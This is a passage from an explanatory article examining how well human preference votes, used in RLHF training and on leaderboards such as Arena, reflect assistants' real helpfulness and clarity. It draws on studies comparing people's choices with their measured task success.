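# Preference votes as a measure of user experience, helpfulness and clarity in AI assistants

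## What are preference votes supposed to measure?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its language model can produce many different answers to the same request, and the companies that build assistants need some way to tell the good ones from the bad. They can check the answer to a sum or a quiz question against an answer key, but most requests, such as those for a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a blood test, don't have one. So developers collect preference votes, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one they prefer.

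A preference vote records only which of two texts a person picked, usually before doing anything with either of them. Developers use these votes to train assistants, and public websites use them to rank assistants. Still, people in both settings tend to read the winner as the more helpful model, and often also as the clearer one or the one that is nicer to use.

### From a vote to a trained model

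Suppose someone asks an assistant how to stop a kitchen tap from dripping and gets two answers. One lays out six steps under bold headings. The other is two sentences long and begins with a question about the type of tap. The person picks the answer with six steps.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that pick becomes a piece of training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, first used this method. The researchers hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small online jobs, to chat with a model about any task that can be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses, chose one and continued the conversation from there. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers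 used that mark only to discard the weakest preferences. All the remaining votes counted equally, and there were no ties. The dripping tap example would have been recorded as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, making it one of roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the votes (their own name for it is "preference model"). This is a language model that takes in a conversation and puts out a single number, and training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers for two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

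$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. No person needs to read these answers, because the reward model's scores replace people's votes. If enough people picked the six bold steps over the short question, the assistant will learn to write bold steps. Anthropic also repeated the whole process, updating its models about once a week for about five weeks and collecting new votes on the latest models' answers.

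Bai and colleagues found that when reward models were trained on helpfulness votes alone, the predicted percentages matched the actual votes very well. They concluded that people who resemble the crowdworkers will prefer the trained assistant at a predictable rate, provided the scores stay within the range they had checked. This conclusion is only about preference, because no step checks whether the assistant's advice worked.

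OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also learned from comparisons through reinforcement learning. According to Bai and colleagues, OpenAI differed from Anthropic in that it began with a stage of supervised learning and did not train for harmlessness.

### From a vote to a public ranking

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, the site sends it to two models without showing their names, and the visitor reads both replies. The instruction in Arena's *How It Works* is to "decide which answer best fits your needs". The site shows the names after the vote. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes on anonymous models count towards the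 ranking.

The options given to voters have varied. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from 2023 and 2024, when visitors could choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons, and since 12 May it has counted those votes as well. Only choices of A or B enter this newer data, because Arena discards cases where the user skips the vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favour the answer on the left of the screen and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its statistical model to adjust for both biases. The adjustment is sensible, but the need for it means that some of these votes reflected an answer's position on the screen rather than how helpful it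 was.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a public model is listed, and most models collect far more. On 22 November, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The top two were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon, with 1,520.

Arena's ranking process also influences how models are trained. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names, and Arena gives them the resulting conversations to help them improve those models. In a post introducing the company, LMArena told its voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained".

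### What the points mean

To get from millions of votes to one number per model, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests and a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Each model gets a score $R$, and the predicted chance that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. With a 20-point gap, the higher model should win about 53% of the time.

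| Gap in points | Predicted wins for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 (first and second on Arena, 22 November 2026) | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 222 (Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, same day) | 78% |
| 400 | 91% |

So the lead at the top of the table comes to one extra win in a hundred contests over an even split, and Granite 4.1 8B, which stood at 1,305, should still take more than a fifth of its contests with the leader. (Arena can also enter features such as length and formatting into the fit, which it calls style control; the prediction then applies to answers that match on those features.)

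This is the reward model's formula in different units. Bai and colleagues convert one unit of reward into about 174 points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Their printed formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, which is correct only if one subtracts the scores in the opposite order.

Because the formula uses only the gap between two scores, adding a constant to every score changes nothing: $(R_A + c) - (R_B + c) = R_A - R_B$. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the top two would score 527 and 520, and the first would still be expected to beat the second 51% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) ranks models using votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. It sets the average model at 1,000 and describes that value as only a reference point. A score therefore doesn't measure a model's absolute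 quality. The same pattern of wins would produce the same table whether the models were all excellent or all useless.

A model's win rate also doesn't show how large a difference voters saw. Each vote counts once, so a model that wins 64% of its contests narrowly gets the same lead as one that wins 64% of them by wide margins. Anthropic's crowdworkers did record how strong their preferences were, but the researchers deliberately set most of that information aside. This matters quite a lot to someone choosing an assistant, because a small but frequent advantage in tone affects them very differently from a rare but very large advantage in accuracy.

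### What voters understood by "helpful"

In an early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that a helpful assistant should "make a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question posed". It should do so concisely, ask for details it lacks, and ideally redirect a misguided request, such as one for help with building a website in assembly language. By that description, the short answer about the tap is arguably the more helpful one, because it asks for a missing detail.

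Askell and colleagues gave raters a much shorter instruction, typically to pick the most helpful and honest response, and conceded that their criteria were "at least somewhat subjective". Bai and colleagues used nearly the same wording a few months later. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them interpret helpfulness "as they see fit".

Leaving helpfulness loosely defined was a deliberate choice, and there is a good argument for it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that they can easily express by choosing between responses but that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. Helpfulness seems to fit that description. A tight definition would have given cleaner votes, but on a narrower question. The argument is stronger for Arena, because the voter also wrote the prompt and presumably knows what it was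 for. The drawback is that the votes reflect whatever voters took "helpful" to mean, along with anything else that influenced them without their noticing.

### Helpfulness, clarity, usability and experience

Judged helpfulness is how helpful an answer seems to the person or model rating it. Measured helpfulness is how much the answer improves what its user then achieves. If the user is fixing a dripping tap, that includes whether the dripping stops, how long the repair takes and whether it causes any damage. Researchers can find out judged helpfulness by asking raters, but to find out measured helpfulness they have to watch people do the task, ideally comparing them with others who do it without the answer or with a different one.

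The same distinction applies to clarity. Judged clarity is how clear an answer seems to its reader, and measured comprehension is what the reader can correctly state or do afterwards. A reader may feel they understood a smooth paragraph about water valves and still not know which valve to close first.

Usability is an older term from the study of how people work with machines and software. The International Organization for Standardization defines it in ISO 9241-11 as how well particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting, judged by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is whether they reach the goal accurately and completely. Efficiency is how much time and effort they need to reach it. Satisfaction is how far using the system meets their needs and expectations. A preference vote bears most directly on satisfaction, but only on part of it, because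 the voter has read the answer and not yet used it. Usability also depends on who the user is. The same assistant can be easy for a plumber to use and very hard for the plumber's customer, so a single usability figure for everyone would make little sense.

User experience is broader still. It covers everything a person perceives and feels in connection with a system before, during and after use, including the wait for a reply, the irritation of explaining the same thing for the third time, and the discovery the next morning that the advice was wrong. A vote records a person's preference at one moment partway through that experience.

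Votes can still be useful as a proxy, which is a substitute for something researchers can't easily measure directly. A school, for example, uses exam marks as a proxy for what pupils know. A proxy has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary test printed so small that half the class can't read it is a poor measure of vocabulary, even if it gives the same marks every time, because it partly measures eyesight. Researchers check construct validity by comparing the proxy with something closer to the target, and by seeing whether the proxy changes when the target doesn't. If removing the bold headings from the six steps shifts the votes sharply, but people repair their taps just as well as before, then the votes reflected something besides measured helpfulness.

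Arena handles precision carefully, but the precision of its scores is a separate matter from what they measure. Arena gives every model a margin of error and a range of ranks that those margins allow. In one snapshot of the text leaderboard, Arena put the top model at 1,526 ± 10, the next at 1,522 ± 5 and the one below at 1,511 ± 6. The leader's true score could be as low as 1,516 and the third model's as high as 1,517, so the leader's possible ranks run from first to third. More votes will shrink those margins, but the scores will still measure preference rather than help. Zilinskas and colleagues write of Compar:IA that such rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability.

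### What has to hold between the vote and the experience

A preference vote can indicate that an answer helped only if the voter can foresee what will help. This is fairly easy with a limerick or a wedding toast, because most of the benefit comes from reading it. With medical advice, computer code or help with a tap, the benefit comes later, so the voter has to predict it. This limit affected a comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which crowdworkers preferred the trained model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 49 points on the Arena scale. The researchers warned in a footnote that the result might not carry over to real-world tasks.

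The voter must also judge the substance of an answer rather than its surface. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Reward models trained on such votes can have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues tested them on a pair of responses in which one assistant admits it can't explain American presidential elections and the other gives a fluent explanation that includes the statement that there are 270 electors in all. (There are 538; a candidate needs 270 to win.) The reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. A reader who didn't already know the number of electors couldn't spot the mistake from the answer alone, and would come away feeling well informed. Anthropic's researchers wrote this example by hand, so it is unlike most of what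 the models had seen, and on the test as a whole the reward model picked the intended answer 86% of the time.

The voters have to resemble the people who will use the assistant, or at least want similar things from it. When Anthropic vetted its workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers selected among them mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the same pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that this batch was unrepresentative, since the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. Some of the disagreement is surely noise on pairs that were nearly equal. But if two groups both judging helpfulness differ on more than a third of the pairs, it is hard to say which answer is more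 helpful without specifying who it is for.

Finally, voters need to keep the same standard over time for votes from different years to be comparable. Chen and colleagues tested this on Arena, using 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. They assume that a voter presses "both are bad" if neither answer reaches the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one or calls a tie. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. As far as network addresses can identify them, the same voters became harsher over time, so changes in who votes can't be the whole explanation.

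The choice between the two answers was much more stable. In 2024, among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The scores are therefore useful for finding out which of two models people prefer. They are much less useful for finding out whether people are satisfied, because "both are bad" was the only button that recorded an absolute verdict, and its meaning drifted. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from Arena's contests in August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, equivalent to a gain of about 220 points. Over the same period, the share of visitors who rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

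## Do people do better with the answers they prefer?

Only a few researchers have let people use the answers they voted on and recorded how well they did. Most of the evidence in favour of votes comes from an easier check, comparing votes with expert judgements or automated test results.

### Agreement with experts and tests

In Arena's first year, the researchers who ran it tested whether its anonymous visitors vote sensibly (Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). They took 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without seeing the models' names, taking three to five minutes a pair to check the facts with a search engine. The visitors agreed with each student on 73% to 83% of the pairs, while the students agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama contests and 79% of the GPT-3.5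 ones. The researchers attributed the difference mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and judged the votes to be of decent quality.

These percentages overstate how well the visitors judged individual answers, because the contests were lopsided. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first student chose it 89.4% of the time. If those figures exclude ties, two people who favoured GPT-4-Turbo at these rates but otherwise picked at random would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75% of the pairs. The visitors and that student agreed on 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between visitors and students, agreement was 5 to 12 points above a baseline calculated the same way. So the visitors could tell which model was stronger, but they agreed with the students about particular answers only modestly more often than a shared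 preference for GPT-4-Turbo would produce.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for assistants that search the web before answering. Three experts judged 100 of the site's contests. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The paper doesn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, because a voter who disagrees with an expert may be right about their own needs. But some voters probably did miss something, because in a sample of about 800 conversations, answers whose citations supported their claims tended to win more votes, and answers with irrelevant citations had almost the same advantage.

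Web applications allow a stricter check, because a program can click through them. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to try out each application as a software tester would. The agent finds the parts it hasn't reached by using a record of which lines of code have run. Language models then score the recorded session on looks, usability and a checklist of what the user asked for, weighted equally. The researchers compared these scores with 197 human votes from an internal copy of Arena's coding site at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Of those votes, 168 (85.3%) went to the application with the higher score.

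Raw votes would probably have done worse, because six annotators had first reviewed every vote and corrected the ones they considered careless. Appearance also counts for a third of the score, so part of the agreement is between a person's opinion of how an application looks and a model's rating of it. Votes and tests agreed on 73.8% of the pairs with the closest scores and on 49 of the 50 pairs with a wide gap. In the one exception, the person chose a polished application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked.

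This is decent evidence that votes detect large differences in quality. But except for parts of the web application scores, the evidence compares one judgement with another, and two people who read the same answer can both be wrong about what will happen when somebody follows it.

### Plans people chose and plans that worked

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, ran the most direct test so far. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 people from university courses and online forums answered difficult questions with the help of a plan, meaning step-by-step instructions. Half of the 300 questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that require several facts. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans. The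 researchers told the model to make the plans differ in detail, length and strategy, and never to give away an answer.

A user first saw the question with both plans and picked the one they thought would help them solve it more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked. The plan appeared one step at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, and the user had 180 seconds to find the answer. The twelve most accurate and fastest users each earned an extra $50, so people had a reason to try. The site collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. (A third of the users skipped the comparisons, and their accuracy and speed were much the same as everyone else's.)

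To find out which plan in each pair was more helpful, Balepur and colleagues had to deal with two problems. A plan can make people more accurate but slower. And a plan that happens to go to several strong users will look more helpful than it is. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of results. Here, each question combined with one of its plans counts as an exam item. Item $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a discriminability $\gamma_i$, which is how sharply it separates strong users from weak ones, and user $j$ has a skill $\theta_j$. The chance that the user answers correctly is

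$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns reward scores into predicted votes, applied here to the gap between a user's skill and an item's difficulty. For correct answers, a companion formula predicts the time taken:

$$\text{expected } \log(\text{time}) = \mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j)$$

A lower difficulty therefore goes with more correct answers and faster ones. (The full version rescales $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for accuracy and time.) The calculation leaves out the time spent on wrong answers, since a long failed attempt could mean confusion or determination. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the attempts. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower difficulty helped more.

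Most users preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, counting a tied vote as half. The researchers also tried several substitutes for users' votes. They asked GPT-4o to judge which plan would help a person more. They had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans with similar tools, to see whether plans that helped the agent also helped people. They also scored the plans with six reward models that ranked highly on a standard test.

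| What researchers used to predict the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's own success | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%. With 150 pairs in each subject, chance can move these figures by about 8 points either way, so the users' votes were statistically no better than guessing, and GPT-4o's apparent lead over them could be luck. In trivia, all six reward models were better at predicting which plan users would vote for (60% to 66%) than which plan would help them, as expected of models trained on votes. In maths, this was true of only two of the six. The reward models also did worse than random guessing at picking the plans that helped the GPT-4o agent, scoring between 35% and 43%.

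People might choose badly for others but well for themselves, which averages like these could hide. Someone who hates maps, for example, might be right to ask for written directions even if most people do better with a map. Planorama assigned the plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare attempts in which users received the plan they had picked with attempts in which they received the one they had turned down. Accuracy and speed hardly differed, so learning each user's tastes would not have closed the gap.

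### Why people picked the wrong plan

The researchers tested whether simple features might explain the votes. For each pair, they measured the differences in number of steps, words per step, overlap with the wording of the question, variety of vocabulary and readability. They then fitted a regression, which finds the weighted sum of these differences that best predicts an outcome. Its adjusted $R^2$ is roughly the share of the variation that the features account for, with a penalty for using many features. This was 0.12 in maths and 0.14 in trivia for users' votes, but close to zero for measured helpfulness (−0.02 and 0.05). The preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models were much easier to predict, at 0.37 and 0.58.

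In both subjects, users preferred plans with fewer steps. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they preferred plans with a plain, repetitive vocabulary, which may have made a plan look well organised. Shorter plans did help more in trivia, but most of the features users preferred had no detectable connection with success.

Balepur and colleagues then read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one of them, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and in each game she makes 4 free throws (worth one point each) and 5 two-pointers. How many three-pointers does she average per game? The more popular plan works with totals for the season:

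- Free throws bring in 4 × 15 = 60 points and two-pointers 5 × 2 × 15 = 150.
- That leaves 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points from three-pointers.
- 135 / 3 = 45 three-pointers, and 45 / 15 = 3 per game.

The less popular plan begins by working out the points per game:

- 345 / 15 = 23 points per game.
- 23 − 4 − (5 × 2) = 9 points from three-pointers.
- 9 / 3 = 3 per game.

(In the first plan, the paper goes straight from the subtraction to 45, omitting the division by three.) Both plans are correct, but only 30% of the people who followed the first, more popular plan got the answer right at the first attempt, compared with 100% for the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the first plan because adding everything up before dividing is familiar advice. The second plan has less arithmetic and smaller numbers, which presumably matters to someone with three minutes and a calculator.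 This difference is easier to notice while doing the sums than while comparing the plans.

Some plans failed in ways that no reader could have foreseen. For one trivia question, users had to name the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Most users preferred a plan to find this with a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the job into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

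The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts on the least helpful plans, some by users and some by the GPT-4o agent. Most of the failures happened at steps where the plan was correct. For example, one plan told the user to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per letter, and the user counted six letters instead of seven. How much a plan helps depends partly on how easily people make mistakes while following it, and checking the plan for errors or reading it quickly reveals little about that.

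### How much of the gap is noise?

Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind preference training "completely fails" for their plans, but they have too little data to support so strong a claim. Their 4,388 attempts across 600 plans work out to about seven per plan, though the averages they report are closer to eight or nine. With so few attempts, the plan that did better in the experiment will sometimes be the worse one.

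Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and another 60%, and eight people try each. The better plan would come out ahead only about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, so even someone who always knew which plan was better would agree with the experiment on only about 66% of such pairs. The real labels are probably more reliable than this, because they use time as well as accuracy and some pairs must differ by more than ten points, but the researchers didn't measure their reliability. They ran the fitting procedure five times and got the same winner for every pair, which shows that the calculation is stable but not that another group of users would have produced the same winners.

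Noisy labels pull every predictor's score towards 50%. If the labels are right with probability $r$ and the votes are right with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree with probability

$$a = qr + (1 - q)(1 - r)$$

Over all 300 pairs, users' votes agreed with the labels 53.8% of the time, and the margin of error reaches up to about 59.5%. Solving for $q$ gives the share of pairs in which voters would really have found the better plan:

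| How often the labels are right | Votes right, if agreement is 53.8% | Votes right, if agreement is 59.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 66% |
| 66% | 62% | 80% |

So judging by these labels, the votes could be anywhere from useless to fairly good. The labels aren't pure noise, because the GPT-4o agent's success predicted them 62.7% of the time in trivia, and random labels can't be predicted. Noise may also explain part of the contrast in the regressions, since a mostly random outcome gives a low $R^2$ whatever features are used.

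The comparison between chosen and rejected plans is more reliable because it pools attempts across many plans and doesn't depend on deciding which plan in each pair was better. It could still miss a weak link between preference and accuracy. If the plans in each pair differ by ten points in accuracy and users choose the better one 60% of the time, the chosen plans will average only two points higher than the rejected ones. If users choose it 80% of the time, the difference will be six points. Since the chosen and rejected plans barely differed, users probably weren't good at picking the better plan, but they may have done slightly better than chance.

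This test was also hard because both plans in a pair came from the same language model, so their quality was often similar. Chiang and colleagues instead compared a strong model with a weak one. In the web application data, too, agreement was lowest where the two candidates were close. People may be able to recognise a bad plan even if they struggle to choose between two reasonable ones.

The tasks were also unusual in that each took at most three minutes and had a single right answer, which made it possible to measure help. Nobody can score a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague this way. Balepur and colleagues accept that preferences still matter, and warn that training on measured help alone could produce assistants that are good for people but that people don't enjoy using.

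### Programmers and students

Evidence from other tasks points in a similar direction. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, and the others used one of seven models, which either autocompleted their code or answered questions in a chat window. The models received no information about the task except what the programmer typed, so programmers had to explain what they wanted, as they would in ordinary work.

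Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. GPT-3.5 cut that by 78 seconds, CodeLlama-34b by 64 and GPT-4o by 60, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b added about 10. Only the change with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model clearly increased the number of tasks people finished. GPT-4o came out after the main study, so the researchers tested it with a later group that they hadn't randomised with the others.

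These programmers didn't cast pairwise votes. Each of them used a single model and had nothing to compare it with. Mozannar and colleagues instead recorded how often people accepted an autocomplete suggestion or copied code from the chat, which software companies can easily log, and at the end asked for a rating of the model's helpfulness out of 10. (The ratings in the table combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model. GPT-4o was available only as a chat model and got 6.9.)

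| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |

The three measures of liking rank the models in the same order, but time saved ranks them differently. CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task, yet they accepted and copied its code least often and gave it the lowest rating. Their comments suggest why. Among those who used its autocomplete version, 54% complained that it lacked context (for example, it offered code in the wrong programming language), compared with about 30% for the other two models. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply instead of five, which several people found annoying, although the delay did not significantly affect their results.

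Acceptance is also a poor guide because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out in the editor and then delete it. So Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 both did better than CodeLlama-7b on that measure, as they did on time saved.

The claim that programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance" is too broad for these numbers. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the mismatch involves only the two CodeLlama models. The gap in acceptance between those two could be chance (p = 0.19), and the gaps in copying weren't significant either. The study does show fairly well that irritations such as a slow reply can lower people's opinion of a model without slowing their work. Similarly, people rated the chat versions as much more helpful than the autocomplete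 versions of the same models but performed about equally well with both.

Balepur had earlier led *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of students learning vocabulary with keyword mnemonics, which tie a new word to a simpler one. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to practise words for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate courses. A student who got a word wrong saw one of two mnemonics for it and rated it from 1 to 5. Once they got the word right, the app showed both mnemonics and asked which would help them learn better. The researchers counted how many attempts students needed with each mnemonic before answering correctly, and treated the one with fewer attempts as more helpful.

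Students voted for the more helpful mnemonic in 41% of 59 pairs and rated it higher in 51% of 73. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 41% runs from about 28% to 53%, so it isn't clearly worse than guessing. Votes and ratings agreed in 67.5% of 80 pairs, so students had fairly stable opinions that didn't match how fast they learned. For individual students, the correlation between a mnemonic's rating and the number of attempts needed to learn the word was −0.06. A strong negative correlation would have meant that students could tell what helped. The correlation may be weak partly because hard words take several attempts even with an excellent mnemonic. The number of attempts also measures only short-term recall, and a mnemonic that works more slowly might help students remember the word for longer.

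These studies cover sums, trivia, programming and vocabulary, and in each one, how much people liked an answer was not a good guide to how much it helped them. None is conclusive alone, and all used models that are now old. There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of Planorama with newer models.

### Would people judge better after using an answer?

If voters misjudge answers because they haven't tried them yet, one remedy is to ask them later. It is easier to ask them at the same point but tell them to think ahead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which 178 people ranked advice from six sources, once by immediate preference and once by how much they expected it to help in the longer term. The two rankings were nearly the same. An ordinary instruction-tuned model beat the other sources 65.4% of the time on preference and 66.7%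 on expected help, while a version trained on human examples won 36.5% and 38.3% of the time. Perhaps people already think about the longer term when they vote, or perhaps they answer both questions from the same general impression. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody followed the advice.

Readers may also fail to notice how answers differ. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers emotional support from a model that played either a friend or a therapist. The two personas differed substantially in how often they endorsed what the person said and how often they offered a new way of looking at it, but lay readers gave them almost the same average score for helpfulness (2.87 and 2.78). This study didn't measure any benefit to users either, so both styles may have been equally helpful.

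The programmers in RealHumanEval gave their ratings at the end of the session, after up to 35 minutes with the model, and still scored CodeLlama-34b below the model that had slowed people down. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) examined what influences such ratings. They asked 162 people to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms, each with the help of one of six models. Beforehand, everyone saw a page introducing their model. A third saw an accurate description, a third saw one of a stronger model and a third saw one of a weaker model. For example, someone might use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

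People rated the model before and after the session. GPT-5 scored the quality of their work, and on a subset human raters agreed with its scores about as well as they agreed with each other. Stronger models led to better work, and the description made no difference to quality. But the quality of a person's work didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. The standardised coefficients, which run from about −1 to 1, were −0.01 and 0.11 on the two rating scales. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted the change much better (0.47 and 0.50), and so did how much their confidence at the tasks had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

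Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model itself. This is too strong for a leaderboard such as Arena, where, as Chen and colleagues point out, votes are blind, so voters can't judge a model by its reputation. Expectations of AI in general can still rise, which fits the increase in "both are bad" votes. The weak link that Morabito and colleagues found is also between quality and changes in opinion, which doesn't rule out a link between quality and the final rating. Someone who correctly expects a strong model and then does good work with it has no reason to change their mind. People also learned from using the model, since those who had seen an inflated description lowered their ratings and those who had seen a modest one raised theirs, and the gap between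 the two groups narrowed without closing.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, with an assistant that offers help without being asked and adapts to a model of each user. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the adaptation, users were about 10 percentage points less accurate than with the matched version, rated their own performance lower and reported more effort. On average, people can evidently notice when help is going badly. But they were judging their own work, and a person who knows that a task went badly may blame themselves rather than the assistant.

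The web application votes belong with this evidence because people can try the applications before choosing between them. Agreement was much higher there than in Planorama, which may be partly because people notice faults such as a broken button when they use an application. The review of the votes and the larger differences in quality may also have contributed. The voter who preferred the application that crashed either never reached the broken part or didn't mind it.

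A clean test would require people to use two answers before voting between them, which is hard to arrange. In Planorama, nobody could try both plans for a question, because whoever finished with the first would already know the answer. The same problem arises with learning a word or fixing a tap. Researchers can instead give people two similar tasks, one for each assistant, but then the vote also depends on which task was easier, and averaging that out takes many more participants. Reading two answers side by side takes a minute and costs almost nothing, which largely explains why nearly all existing votes come from people who haven't yet used the answers.

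## Do people prefer the answers they understand best?

Clarity should be one of the easier qualities for a voter to judge. After reading two answers about fixing a dripping tap, a voter presumably knows which one they could follow, but can't tell from reading alone whether either will stop the drip. So votes might be a good guide to clarity even if they are a weak guide to helpfulness.

The evidence is hard to combine because some researchers measure how clear readers find an answer, a few measure how well readers understand it, and others compute a readability score from the text alone. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

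### What a readability formula counts

The best-known formula is Flesch reading ease, which the writing expert Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text, and plain English usually scores between 60 and 70. Here are two possible answers to the question about the dripping tap:

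- Answer A: "Shut the stop tap. Pull the stem. Check the seat for pits and dress it."
- Answer B: "Turn off the water underneath the sink. Then unscrew the handle and replace the rubber washer inside, which is probably worn."

| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 15 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 5 − 84.6 × 1 | 117 |
| B | 21 | 2 | 32 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 10.5 − 84.6 × 1.524 | 67 |

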